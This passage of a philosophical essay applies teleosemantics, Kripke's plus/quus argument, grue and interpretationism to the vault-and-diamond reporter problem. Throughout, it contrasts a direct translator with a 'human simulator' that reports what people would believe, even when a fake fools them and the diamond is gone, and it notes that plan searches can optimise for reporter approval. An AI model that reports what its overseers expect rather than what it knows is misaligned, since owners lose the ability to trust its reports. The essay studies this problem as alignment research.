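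Millikan's theory, with the owner as user, is therefore useful for identifying answers that fail the owner. Neander's is better for predicting what a reporter will do, as it is for predicting that the kimu will follow the flag. But developers can apply Neander's theory only if they already know what the reporter responds to.

### One history, two reporters

If content comes from selection, two systems with the same selection history should have the same content. This makes it hard to distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator, because both could have trained on the same cases with the same labels and reached zero loss.

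A toy reporter shows how close the two histories can be. Its answer is a number, a, where 1 stands for "Yes" and 0 for "No":

a = w₁ · x₁ + w₂ · x₂

Here x₁ is a state of the predictor that equals 1 when the predictor has concluded that the diamond is on the pedestal, and 0 otherwise. The other state, x₂, equals 1 when the predictor expects people to believe that the diamond is there. The weights w₁ and w₂ determine how much each state counts. With h as the label and η as a small step size, gradient descent on the squared error changes each weight by

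Δwᵢ = −η · (a − h) · xᵢ

In every easy case x₁ and x₂ are equal, so both weights change by the same amount at every step. Three training runs with different starting weights gave the following results.

| Starting weights (w₁, w₂) | Final weights | Answer to a diamond in plain view | Answer to a convincing fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, −0.2 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.2, 0.8 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

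The first run produces a direct translator, the second a human simulator, and the third a mixture. Each run adds 0.2 to both weights. The error depends only on the sum of the weights, which starts at 0.6 in every run, so a developer would see the same error curve each time. The reporters differ only because of their starting weights, which developers normally set at random.

In a real network, one state may be easier to read than another, so the weights attached to it grow faster. Training can then favour one reporter, as assumed in the arguments about complexity and speed. But that preference would come from how the network stores information, not from the labels, which reward both reporters equally.

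So if content depends on what training rewarded, Y has the same content in all three reporters. If Y is about the diamond, the human simulator's answer about the fake is false, and if Y is about what people would believe, the direct translator's answer is false. If the training history doesn't determine which, as in Fodor's pond, neither answer is definitely about the diamond or definitely about what people would believe.

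### What each part was kept for

Teleosemanticists can reply that functions belong to parts. Neander defines the function of an item in an organism by what earlier items of that type did to help. Bats and nightjars both catch insects in the dark, but bats find them by echolocation and nightjars by sight. Natural selection favored the same result in both animals, but a bat's ear and a nightjar's eye have different functions because they helped in different ways.

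In the toy example, the direct translator got its training score through the connection from x₁, which carried the predictor's conclusion about the diamond. The human simulator got the same score through the connection from x₂, which carried a prediction of what people would believe. On this reply, training kept a part of the first reporter because it tracked the diamond, and a part of the second because it tracked human belief.

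The reply separates the reporters, but it is unclear how much of that separation comes from selection. In the easy cases, x₁ tracked human belief as well as it tracked the diamond. To say that training kept the connection because it tracked the diamond, we have to add that x₁ would have been 0 if there had been a fake. That is a fact about how the part works, and it made no difference during training. Eyes and ears differ in this respect because echoes and flashes of light repeatedly affect an animal's life in different ways.

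The reply is stronger if we consider the earlier training that gave the predictor these two states. In the example of the fake picture that tears, a predictor that tracks only appearances will predict that the diamond stays in view, while one that also tracks the diamond will predict the empty pedestal. Training would therefore reward a predictor for having separate states for the diamond and its appearance. The same is arguably true of a language model's states for lightning and for what people think about lightning. The difference between fact and belief then mattered in the training that produced each state, and Y could inherit its content from whichever state the reporter reads.

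This version of the reply also has limits. If a theft never affects any frame of any video, no training on video can reward a predictor for tracking it. If a human simulator does its own inference from the video instead of using a ready-made state for human belief, its parts have no history except the reporter's training. Developers would also have to find out which state the reporter reads before they could say what Y is about. Above all, the reply assumes that training on prediction can select for states about the world.

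### What tuning rewards

Philosophers disagree about that assumption, mainly as it applies to language models. Pretraining teaches these models to predict text. Tuning, a shorter stage, then adjusts their weights using people's judgements of the models' answers.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask whether the vectors inside a language model can be about things such as uranium, regardless of how people interpret them. They require that a state carry information about the thing, and that it have a history of selection that gives it the function of carrying that information. They think the first condition is easy to meet, because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world. The link is indirect, but most people also know about enriched uranium only from what others say or write.

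For the second condition they rely mainly on tuning. In their simplified example, judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. Training then makes the preferred kind of answer more probable. Success now depends on how accurate the answers are, so the states that help the model succeed acquire the function of tracking how things are. The model can still get things wrong, because a state can fail to perform its function.

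More tentatively, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model can predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. They expect this mostly in limited domains with strict rules. Their best example is Othello-GPT, a small network trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found directions in its internal states that encode which squares each player holds, and when they altered the states along those directions, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board.

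*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) applies the same kind of theory but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a pretrained model's states represent how words occur together, and that tuning redirects those states towards the beliefs people express in text and ratings. It adds that a system can be competent about the world, at least in the sense of understanding it, without having states directed at the world. If that is right, a reporter could be very useful on easy questions even though its states were only ever about what people think.

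Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to using teleosemantics for these systems at all. A frog that misjudges a fly goes hungry, so the animal that has the state also suffers the consequences of its errors. A model in tuning doesn't. It is selected for producing text that raters approve of, and the raters are the ones who interact with the world, so the model's link to the world depends on theirs. A rater who marks an answer as accurate has compared it with her own beliefs, and the model receives only her mark. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) similarly argues that language models have access to truths about the world only through people, who can easily distort them.

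Cojocariu also distinguishes states that merely have causes in the world from states that respond to changes in it. The frog's detector stops firing when the fly leaves. If settlers took a language model to Mars, their use of "outside" would soon change, because outside would now be a deadly vacuum. The model would keep suggesting that they step outside for fresh air until somebody trained it on Martian text. This objection applies less to the vault's predictor, because its camera would show it the new surroundings. It still applies to the labels, which reach the reporter only through people.

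Grindrod (2024) raises a different doubt about tuning in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*. Pretraining is what makes language models impressive, so it would be odd if a relatively marginal procedure like tuning determined whether they have content. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive is separate from having content. Many simple animals have states with content, and a small change in training can introduce a new standard of success. Their reply seems right, but it doesn't settle whether the new standard is truth or approval.

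Grindrod thinks we should stop looking for the meaning of a model's outputs in its internal states. Theories of linguistic content explain what words mean when somebody uses them, and words depend on a language that already exists. By that standard, a model's outputs can be meaningful even if its states fail every test for mental content. A liar chooses words for the belief they will produce in the listener, but the words keep their ordinary meaning, which is why the lie is false. A human simulator's "Yes" to a fake can likewise keep its ordinary meaning and be false, as it was on the externalist view.

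The following table compares these views. The last column extends each of them to the vault.

| View | Pretraining selects for | Tuning selects for | The human simulator's "Yes" to a fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | the next word and, in some domains, the facts behind it | accuracy, where judges reward it | false |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* | how words occur together | what people believe | true |
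| Cojocariu | regularities in text | text that raters approve of | has no link to the world except through the raters |
| Grindrod | the next word | too little to give states content | false in English, whatever the state behind it |

These views differ on two premises. One is that a system's success must matter to the system itself, as a meal matters to a frog. Cojocariu requires this, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't. The disagreement matters little to the owner, because a reporter with nothing at stake can still give right or wrong answers about the diamond.

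The other premise matters more. When a judge rewards an answer she believes to be true, either its truth or her belief could count as what training selected for. The training history can't decide between them if she is always right, but it can if she is sometimes wrong in predictable ways. In the earlier example with a hundred wrong labels, people's beliefs explain every reward, while the truth leaves those hundred unexplained. Coelho Mollo and Millière could treat the hundred as noise, since a system can have a selected function and sometimes fail to perform it. But in these cases training rewarded the human simulator for being wrong about the diamond, so the claim that tuning selects for belief fits the record better.

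Developers could change the record by basing the reward on something other than a person's impression. In a post about the published version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to newer models that control robots, where training keeps some internal states because they help the system choose actions that succeed. The vault's developers could similarly carry out a plan, open the vault and test the stone. This would reward tracking the diamond in some cases where the video misleads people, but not when the fake also passes the test.

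### Always wrong or always right

A human simulator is always right if Y is about what people would believe, but if Y is about the diamond, it is wrong whenever a fake would fool them.

Angela Mendelovici argues that theories like Dretske's, Fodor's and Millikan's have difficulty allowing for reliable misrepresentation, in which a state is wrong in the same way again and again. For example, if physical objects aren't really coloured, then colour vision is always wrong about them in a regular way. But on a theory that bases content on what a state tracks, colour vision represents some property that surfaces do have, such as the way they reflect light, and is therefore accurate. Marc Artiga replies that teleosemantics can accommodate most cases of reliable misrepresentation, and that its failure to accommodate the rest is no objection.

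The human simulator is one of the easier examples for Artiga. Its "Yes" coincided with a real diamond throughout the easy cases, so a period of success could fix its content, and the errors come later, when conditions change. Dretske's marine bacteria are similar. They contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards mud without oxygen, and a bar magnet held above them will lead them up to their deaths. A teleosemanticist can say that the bacteria are wrong about the oxygen whenever this happens, but one can also say that their magnets correctly indicate the direction of the local magnetic field.

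A harder case would be a reporter that had never said "Yes" when a real diamond was present. Developers could easily produce one by training it entirely in a simulated vault. If they then install it in a real vault, the owner will assume its answers are about the real diamond, but the reporter has no past success with real diamonds that could give its "Yes" that content.

The reporter's answers are the same whichever description we choose. An owner who knew when somebody had tampered with the camera could reverse the answers of a reporter that was "always wrong about the diamond", but that owner wouldn't need the reporter. The descriptions do suggest different remedies: more training might help a reporter that is wrong about the diamond, but if it is right about what people would believe, further training on similar labels will change nothing. The second prediction is better, because a human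 simulator already has zero loss on those labels.

### A reporter made by chance

Donald Davidson imagined a random collision of particles producing an exact physical replica of him, called Swampman. Swampman talks as Davidson would, and Davidson's friends notice no difference. But Swampman has no history of selection, so on standard teleosemantic theories his states have no functions and he has no beliefs.

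Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the equivalent for language models. Somebody sets up a network with random weights, and by an extraordinary coincidence they are identical to those of a fully trained model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that its states are not about anything in the world, because without a history nothing makes some of its outputs successes and others failures. They also consider a model that goes through pretraining only and happens to end up with the weights of a fully tuned one. Its states would have whatever content pretraining can give, while those that owe their content to tuning in the ordinary model would lack it. On this view content can differ from state to state within one network, as the reply about parts requires. (An ordinary copy of a trained model is different, since its weights are what they are because of the original's training.)

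Many people find it incredible that Swampman has no thoughts. Millikan and Neander reply that intuition is a poor guide here, just as people in 1700 could imagine water that wasn't H₂O, though such water is impossible. David Papineau allows that Swampman might have thoughts, but says teleosemantics describes what thoughts are in the actual world, where nothing like him exists. Others don't require a history of selection. On Bence Nanay's account, for example, a trait has the function of doing something if doing it would contribute to the organism's fitness. A chance reporter has no fitness of its own, and if we substitute the owner's interests, Y is about the diamond in every reporter, however the reporter works.

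The developers face this difficulty whatever they think about Swampman's mind. Suppose chance produces two reporters, one with the weights of a direct translator and the other with the weights of a human simulator. On the historical view, neither has states about anything. Yet the first will answer "No" to a convincing fake and the second will answer "Yes", just as trained reporters with the same weights would. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that a good theory of content for neural networks should help predict what happens when we intervene on their states. For these two reporters, we can make those predictions from an account of how the weights work, and adding a history would not improve them.

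Coelho Mollo and Millière think that even brief tuning would begin to give the chance model's states functions, and therefore content. But suppose the developers train the chance human simulator on the usual easy cases. It matches every label, so its loss is zero and gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. Either its states acquire content without any change in the reporter, or no amount of training on those cases will give them content, even though the same training would give content to a reporter that began with a few mistakes.

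## Kripke's rule-following problem and the function a reporter has learned

According to teleosemantics, a reporter's training sets a standard that its answers can meet or fail to meet. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke has an imaginary sceptic argue that no past or present fact about a speaker sets such a standard. Kripke drew the argument from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings, though he doubted that Wittgenstein would have approved of his version.

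### Plus and quus

Suppose that every number you have ever added was smaller than 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant a different function, called quus. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* sets it out as follows:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

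x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits quus as well as it fits addition. The sceptic agrees that 68 and 57 make 125, but he asks what fact makes it true that you meant addition by "plus". He allows you a perfect memory and access to every fact about your behaviour and your mind. If you can't find a fact that rules out quus, he concludes that there isn't one. The same argument applies to every other word, including those you are using now, so he concludes that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called this conclusion "insane and intolerable" and looked for a way to grant the argument without accepting the conclusion.

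The sceptic can raise the same doubt if you reply that you learned a method for adding. Suppose the method is to count out x marbles, then y marbles, push the heaps together and count the lot. By "count" you might have meant "quount", which gives the usual result unless one of the heaps had 57 marbles or more, and then gives 5. Any instruction that explains "count" will need explaining in turn.

Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, argues that the sceptic can ask what determines the content of thoughts as well as the meaning of words. If a thought determined what you meant by "plus", something would have to determine what the thought was about, so appealing to thoughts doesn't stop the regress. The same question arises for a predictor's internal state, which someone might read as "diamond" or as "diamond, or a fake of a kind that never came up in training".

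### A quus for the vault

Kripke was writing about people, but one can build a reporter on the pattern of quus. Let T(z) be the direct translator's answer when the predictor is in state z, and S(z) the human simulator's answer. A third reporter, Q, works like this:

Q(z) = T(z), if people can judge the case

Q(z) = S(z), otherwise

Q translates wherever the developers can check its answers and simulates people everywhere else. It fits all the labels and would fit any further labels of the same sort, just as quus would fit any further sums of numbers below 57.

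In the cases that people can judge, however, T and S give the same answer, so Q gives the human simulator's answer in every case. A machine that switched between two methods would differ internally from one that always simulated people, but both would give the same answer to every question. The human simulator is therefore already related to the direct translator as quus is to plus.

Asking the reporter to explain itself has the same problem as the marbles example. If it replies that it looks up where the predictor has placed the diamond, that reply is just another output, which a human simulator would also produce if people expect to hear it.

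### Dispositions and broken machines

The best-known reply to the sceptic is that you meant addition because you were disposed to give sums. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Similarly, you would have said 125 if anyone had asked you for 68 + 57, whereas someone who meant quus would have said 5.

Kripke objects that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. The sceptic can propose a new function that fits all your dispositions, because it agrees with addition for every pair of numbers you could handle and gives 5 only for the rest.

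The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) discusses Simon Blackburn's point that a glass on Earth would also break on Alpha Centauri, even though no glass could survive the journey. Likewise, perhaps you would give the right sum for enormous numbers if your dispositions could operate on them. Boghossian replies that the glass wouldn't have to change to be on Alpha Centauri, while you might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. You could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess with such a brain, but that doesn't mean you have the potential to be world champion.

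Dispositions also include errors. Someone who always forgets to carry answers 28 to 19 + 19. We would like to say that this person is adding badly, but if people mean whatever function their answers follow, this person is computing some other function perfectly. Jared Warren suggests counting only the answers people give when they are sober, rested and undistracted, provided that mistakes become proportionally rarer as the number of sums grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that a clear-headed person whose answers are correct sums might still mean a quus-like function and be making mistakes in computing it. To rule this out, Warren would have to add that the person means addition, which is what he set out to explain.

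Kripke thought that nearly every objection to the dispositional view comes down to a further objection, that a disposition concerns what you *will* answer rather than what you *should* answer. If you meant addition, you should answer 125, even if you are tired and about to say 115. Boghossian partly explains this "should" by saying that any meaningful word has conditions of correct use, so whatever gives a word its meaning has to determine which uses are correct.

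Kripke also considers someone who builds an adding machine and declares that "plus" means whatever function the machine computes. The machine is finite too, and its gears can slip or its wires melt. If it shows 5 for 68 + 57, it may be a broken adding machine or a quus machine that is working correctly. To decide which, we have to know what its designer intended, and the sceptic was already asking about such intentions.

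### What the weights settle

A reporter is a machine of this sort, but the finitude objection has much less force against it. Its weights and architecture fix an output for every input it can take, or the probability of each output if the developers let it choose among answers at random. The number of possible inputs is huge but finite. For example, a predictor's state that consists of 1,000 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, can take 2 to the power 16,000 values. We don't have to imagine the reporter with a bigger brain to say that it has a definite response to each of them. So there is a fact about whether it would answer "No" to a particular undetectable fake, even if two developers disagree about it.

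The developers' problem is therefore different from the sceptic's. The sceptic grants you all the facts and denies that they determine what you mean, whereas the developers are missing a fact. They have every weight, but they can't work out what the reporter will do with an undetectable fake because they don't know which of the predictor's states correspond to one. Someone with unlimited time and a complete understanding of the predictor could find out which function the reporter computes. But that person could still ask which function it *ought* to compute, and so which of its outputs are errors.

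Nothing in the weights answers this second question. A stray particle can flip a bit in the computer's memory, so that the chip gives an output the weights don't imply. Engineers call this a fault because they judge the chip's output against the stored weights. The weights can't be judged against themselves in the same way. Floridi and his co-authors argue similarly in *On Malfunctioning Software* that a program, considered apart from any particular copy running on a computer, can have unintended effects but can't fail to do its job as a broken tool can.

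When the human simulator answers "Yes" to a fake, it computes exactly what its weights specify. We can call that answer an error only by a standard outside the weights, such as the developers' purpose or the function that training selected for.

*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes artificial agents that learned by reinforcement to signal their own state with a particular symbol, although nobody had given them a rule for it. Philosophers can disagree about whether the agents follow a rule or merely behave in accord with one, but their disagreement doesn't change the structural facts. The owner of the vault can likewise learn what a reporter will do without settling whether it follows a rule.

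### Simplicity as a reason and as a cause

Kripke denies that addition's being simpler than quus is a reason to think you meant addition. Simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses about some fact, but the sceptic says there is no fact about which one you meant. People also ordinarily know what they mean without inferring it from anything, let alone from the simplest explanation of their past sums.

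Simplicity can still cause a network to learn one function and not another. Take a very small network that receives two numbers and outputs

a = w₁ · x + w₂ · y

and train it on a varied set of sums in which both numbers are below 57. The only weights that give zero error are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so the trained network answers 125 to 68 + 57. No setting of its weights would produce quus.

Now add a switch, s, that equals 0 when both numbers are below 57 and 1 otherwise:

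a = (1 − s) · (w₁ · x + w₂ · y) + s · v

During training s is always 0, so the weight v never affects an answer, and gradient descent leaves it at its starting value. If v starts at 5, the trained network computes quus exactly, and if it starts at 0, the network answers 0 to every large sum. The two networks trained on the same examples and got the same perfect score, but they differ on 68 + 57 because their builder gave v different starting values. A developer who leaves out the switch makes the network learn addition but does not refute the sceptic.

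Large networks can represent both kinds of function. One explanation of why they generalise well is that many more settings of their weights produce simple functions than complicated ones, so training is more likely to reach a simple one. That bias would favour plus over quus. It would favour the direct translator only if translation is the simpler function for that network, and the counterexamples to complexity penalties are cases where it isn't.

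Experiments on arithmetic give some idea of what happens beyond the training examples. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use plus and quus to question how researchers test language models. They found that models added numbers almost perfectly up to the greatest length they had trained on, but that accuracy collapsed beyond it. They also examined six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range, some by a lot, but none removed the collapse. An earlier paper, *Machines of Meaning* (2024), also used plus and quus, to warn against confusing a formal model of language with language itself.

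Barman and colleagues argue that a model that had learned the rule for addition would get gradually worse on longer numbers, and they read the sudden collapse as the failure we should expect from Kripke's example of plus and quus. But Kripke's argument doesn't predict a collapse, because the sceptic can put his question even to someone who never gets a sum wrong. The experiments bear on the developers' question of whether success on checked cases carries over to unchecked ones. They are limited evidence even on that question, because earlier studies found that the result depends heavily on how a network represents the positions of the digits. A model may fail on long numbers because it never learned to use the later positions. A reporter could fail similarly on hard cases, giving useless answers that neither translate what the model knows nor simulate what anyone would believe.

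### Green and grue

Nelson Goodman raised a related puzzle about evidence. A thing is grue if it is green before a certain date and blue from then on. Until that date, every green emerald examined is also grue, so the evidence that emeralds are green seems to support equally the claim that they are grue. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, but "green" would seem contrived for the same reason to someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which means blue before the date and green from then on. That person would define "green" as grue before the date and bleen from then on.

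The two reporters are symmetric in the same way. We consider only yes-or-no questions and call C the set of cases in which people would reach the same conclusion as the predictor.

| Reporter | Described by what the predictor concludes | Described by what people would believe |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | Give the predictor's conclusion | Give people's belief in C, and its opposite elsewhere |
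| Human simulator | Give the predictor's conclusion in C, and its opposite elsewhere | Give people's belief |

The direct translator has a shorter description than the human simulator in one vocabulary and a longer one in the other, so anyone who claims that translation is simpler has to specify the vocabulary.

A standard result about description length limits how far two languages can disagree. Let K_A(f) be the length of the shortest program for the function f in a general-purpose programming language A, and K_B(f) its length in another such language, B. Then

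K_A(f) ≤ K_B(f) + c

where c is the length of a program, written in A, that runs programs written in B. The constant c is the same for every f, so for very complicated functions the choice of language hardly matters. It can easily matter when we compare two particular reporters. If the direct translator is 50,000 bits shorter in one language and c is 200,000, the human simulator may be shorter in the other.

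The layout of the network and the states that the predictor already contains determine which function takes little training to reach, so developers don't have to decide which language is the right one. Goodman wanted to know which words we are entitled to extend from examined cases to new ones, whereas developers want to know how a network will in fact extend its training. They can study that by training many networks whose hard cases they can check. The philosopher David Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others whatever words we use, but he offered this as a limit on how to interpret people, not as a theory of how they learn.

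### What the community would say

In his own solution, Kripke stops looking for a fact that makes it true that you mean addition. He argues instead that other people are entitled to *say* you do if your answers agree with theirs in enough cases. Suppose a customer gives a grocer a slip marked "five red apples", and the grocer counts out five. As long as such exchanges go smoothly, each can take the other to mean five by "five". A person who has lived alone from birth has nobody to disagree with, so whatever seems right to him is right, and he has no use for the idea of a mistake. Kripke concludes that we can't describe him, considered alone, as following a rule.

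*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) applies Kripke's problem to AI. It argues that no fact about an isolated system determines the correct way to continue a pattern. On its account, practices of correction determine this, and training on human language isn't enough to make a system take part in them. The reporter isn't completely isolated, because people wrote its labels, but that connection could make the problem worse.

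Suppose a fake fools everyone who watches the video, so they all say the diamond is there. If the right answer is whatever the community agrees on, then it is "Yes". The human simulator would be correct by definition, because it outputs what people would say, and the direct translator's "No" would be a mistake even though the diamond is gone.

Kripke rejected the version of his view on which the sum of two numbers is, by definition, the answer that nearly everyone would give. That would be another theory of what fact makes us mean addition, with the community's dispositions replacing the speaker's. He was describing when we may say that someone means addition, and that doesn't make agreement about a sum, or about a diamond, proof that the answer is true.

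A community's practice also includes procedures and corrections as well as verdicts. Kripke allows that someone who gives a wrong answer can still count as adding if the answer seems to come from the procedure the rest of us use. If a whole class forgets to carry and writes 28 for 19 + 19, the teacher doesn't accept 28 as the answer, and the pupils check their working, find the missing ten and cross the answer out. *Data Evolution by Wittgenstein's Rule Following* (2026) likewise takes Wittgenstein to hold that a rule has force only within a practice in which people learn, apply and correct it.

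People correct themselves about diamonds too. They take a doubtful stone to a jeweller, and if it turns out to be glass, they say it never was a diamond. So a verdict that everyone shares can still be wrong by the standards those people use to correct themselves. The human simulator reproduces the verdict people would reach from the video and the plan. If someone later opened the vault, tested the stone and found that it was glass, those people would withdraw that verdict and say the reporter's "Yes" had been false all along.

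Training labels record people's judgments but not their later corrections. Barman and colleagues contrast a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, with a model that is tested only against a benchmark, "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The labels are frozen in the same sense. If an owner discovers a month later that the stone is glass, everyone changes their mind, but the label still reads "Yes" until somebody edits it.

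This reply works less well for a fake that no test will ever expose, because no correction ever comes. Blackburn objects that Kripke's community is in the same position as the solitary speaker, since whatever seems right to the community is right, and its dispositions are also finite. This would remove a difference that Kripke's interpretation depends on, because, as Wright (1984) points out, its case against a private language isn't meant to extend to a whole community. A defender could say that the "Yes" is wrong because people would reject it if they had watched the theft, but this brings back dispositions under ideal conditions. It seems better to say that people use "diamond" for stones made of a certain material, and accept that a stone may not be a diamond even if nobody ever finds out. That is close to externalism about reference, and the sceptic would ask what makes this account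 of how they use the word true.

Kripke's test for meaning also has an awkward result for the reporters, because the human simulator passes easily and the direct translator may fail. The simulator agrees with people in all the simple cases, makes the same mistakes they do, and changes its answer as they would if the video goes on to show a jeweller rejecting the stone. The direct translator answers "No" while everyone is looking at what they take to be a diamond. If it does this often and nobody opens the vault, people may decide that it is broken, or that it doesn't mean diamond by "diamond", and retrain it until it agrees with them.

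## Interpretationism and reporters that behave alike

Kripke's community judges a speaker by whether the speaker's answers agree with everyone else's. Interpretationists look instead at everything the speaker says and does. On their view, a system has whatever beliefs, desires and meanings the best overall interpretation assigns to it, and no further fact could make that interpretation wrong. So a reporter's "No" is about the diamond if that reading makes better sense of the reporter than any other.

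### Karl and his interpreter

In 1974, David Lewis imagined an interpreter who has every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what goes on in his brain, and must work out from scratch what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean. Lewis was replying to Donald Davidson, who had named this task "radical interpretation" the year before. Davidson's interpreter has only behaviour to go on. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, contrasts the two versions and observes that purely behavioural approaches have gradually fallen out of favour. Lewis's version lets the interpreter also use facts about a system's inner mechanism.

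The interpreter has to work out beliefs and meanings together. Suppose a stranger says "gorp" whenever a tram comes round the corner. If he can tell trams from buses, "gorp" probably means tram, but if he mistakes trams for buses, it may mean bus. Davidson addresses this problem with the principle of charity, by which the interpreter assumes that a speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, and chooses meanings that fit this assumption. On this principle, the stranger can still be wrong about a particular tram, but not about nearly everything.

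Desires complicate this further. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, quote Robert Stalnaker's account, which defines belief and desire in terms of each other. To want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. An interpreter therefore has to assign beliefs and desires together.

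We could predict a chess program's next move by tracing the currents through the chip or reading the code, but it is much quicker to ask what a player who wanted to win would do. Daniel Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. In his version of interpretationism, if we can reliably predict a thing's behaviour this way over a wide range of situations, then it really does have beliefs and desires.

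At least two packages predict what the human simulator will answer when a convincing fake is on the pedestal.

| Reading | What it wants to do | What it believes | Its "Yes" is |
|---|---|---|---|
| honest but fooled | say whether the diamond is there | the diamond is there | false |
| obliging | say what people would believe | people would believe the diamond is there | true |

The "honest but fooled" reading is plausible. An honest person who had watched the video would give the same answers, and we would say she was mistaken about the diamond. But the principle of charity favours the obliging reading, on which the reporter makes no mistakes.

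The predictor attached to the reporter gives a better reason to prefer the obliging reading. It forecast the video correctly only because it took the tampering into account. If we interpret predictor and reporter as one system, that system has worked out that the diamond is gone, so its "Yes" must be either a lie or a statement about what people would believe. If we interpret the reporter alone, it is much like the honest viewer. Interpretationists therefore need a way to decide how much of a machine to treat as a single thinker.

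### Three degrees of likeness

Two reporters can behave alike over a narrow range of cases or a wide one. Let R₁(q, z) and R₂(q, z) be their answers to question q when the predictor is in state z. The reporters are:

alike in training, if R₁(q, z) = R₂(q, z) for every q and z in the training data

alike in use, if R₁(q, z) = R₂(q, z) for every q and z that will ever come up

alike throughout, if R₁(q, z) = R₂(q, z) for every possible q and z

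The direct translator and the human simulator behave alike in training. Most interpretationists can still assign them different contents, because an interpretation has to fit what a system would do as well as what it has done. The two reporters would answer differently about a fake, even if nobody has made one yet.

That doesn't help developers who can observe only the training cases. Friedl and colleagues describe the same ambiguity in a system trained on an engineer's labels to report whether computer code is correct, and they generalise it in an impossibility theorem. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, and the training method doesn't favour any agent that performs optimally in training over another. The method may then produce an agent that simulates the evaluator instead of an honest one. The theorem doesn't establish how likely this is,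 and it doesn't apply to a method that favours honest agents for reasons other than their performance in training.

Suppose that no thief ever makes a fake good enough to fool people, so the two reporters behave alike in use. An interpretationist who counted only actual behaviour would have to give them the same contents. What "Yes" meant last year would then depend on whether a forger succeeds next year, which is hard to believe. It is more plausible that the reporters differ in content all along and the owner is lucky that the difference never shows.

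The cases that come up can also depend on which reporter the owner installs. If the vault's search adjusts its plans to get the reporter's approval, it will concentrate on plans that reporter approves. Developers therefore can't show that two reporters are alike in use by testing both on cases that arose while only one was running.

The direct translator and the human simulator behave differently in some cases. But the human simulator always behaves like Q, the reporter modelled on quus, which translates when people can judge the case and simulates them otherwise. If only behaviour counts, the human simulator and Q have the same beliefs. Lewis's interpreter can also look inside them and may conclude that their beliefs differ. The internal difference could matter to developers who wanted to modify the reporter, because disabling Q's switch to simulation could leave a direct translator, while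 the human simulator contains no translation to recover.

### A giant table of answers

Ned Block (1981) described a machine that behaves intelligently without being intelligent. Its programmers write out and store every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. Whenever somebody types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins like the current one and prints the next line. It could hold any hour-long conversation, but most people agree that it understands nothing, because the programmers did all the thinking.

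Developers could build a small reporter that is just a lookup table. If the predictor's state consisted of 20 yes-or-no values, there would be 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible states. Someone with a working direct translator could ask it about the diamond in each state and write down the answers. The table would then give the same answer as the translator to that question in every state, so a purely behavioural interpretationist would have to say that the table believes whatever the translator believes.

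One defence is that such machines can't exist at full scale. For the state of 1,000 numbers in the discussion of Kripke, the table would need 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ rows, a number with more than 4,800 digits. The number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. A theory of which real things have beliefs might reasonably exclude a machine that nobody could build. But the small table is easy to build, and it seems to understand nothing. Lewis's interpreter can avoid the problem by considering how the answers are produced, so I think Block's example is a good reason to prefer Lewis's version to a purely behavioural one.

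The owner of the vault has less reason to care whether the table believes its answers, since they are as reliable as the translator's either way. The owner needs to know whether the developers copied the answers from a direct translator or from a human simulator. An owner who doesn't know which states involve a fake can't tell this from the table alone.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related worry, that language models merely memorise text. They cite a network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to do modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. At first it got every training sum right but did badly on new ones. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it had learned a general method and did well on both. Researchers also trained Othello-GPT without any games from one of the four possible openings, and it did equally well on games from that opening. This evidence that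 the networks did more than store their training examples favours neither reporter, because a human simulator also applies a general method to new cases.

### Charity and agreement

The principle of charity can mislead an interpreter who is mistaken about the facts. Suppose the owner interprets the direct translator over 100 episodes. In 90 of them the diamond is in plain view, and in the other 10 there is a convincing fake, so the owner believes the diamond is there in all 100. In those 10, the plan also reads one memory location repeatedly, as in the earlier example, and the owner thinks this is harmless. The table compares two readings of a reporter's "Yes" by how often each makes the reporter agree with the owner.

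| What "Yes" might mean | Direct translator agrees with the owner | Human simulator agrees with the owner |
|---|---|---|
| the diamond is there | 90 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| the diamond is there and the plan leaves that memory location alone | 100 of 100 | 90 of 100 |

An owner who maximises agreement will take the direct translator's "No" to mean only that the plan reads that memory location. The owner therefore misses the warning about the theft, although the reporter gave it every time. The human simulator will seem to talk about the diamond and never be wrong. The owner is judging correctness by their own beliefs, as the human simulator does.

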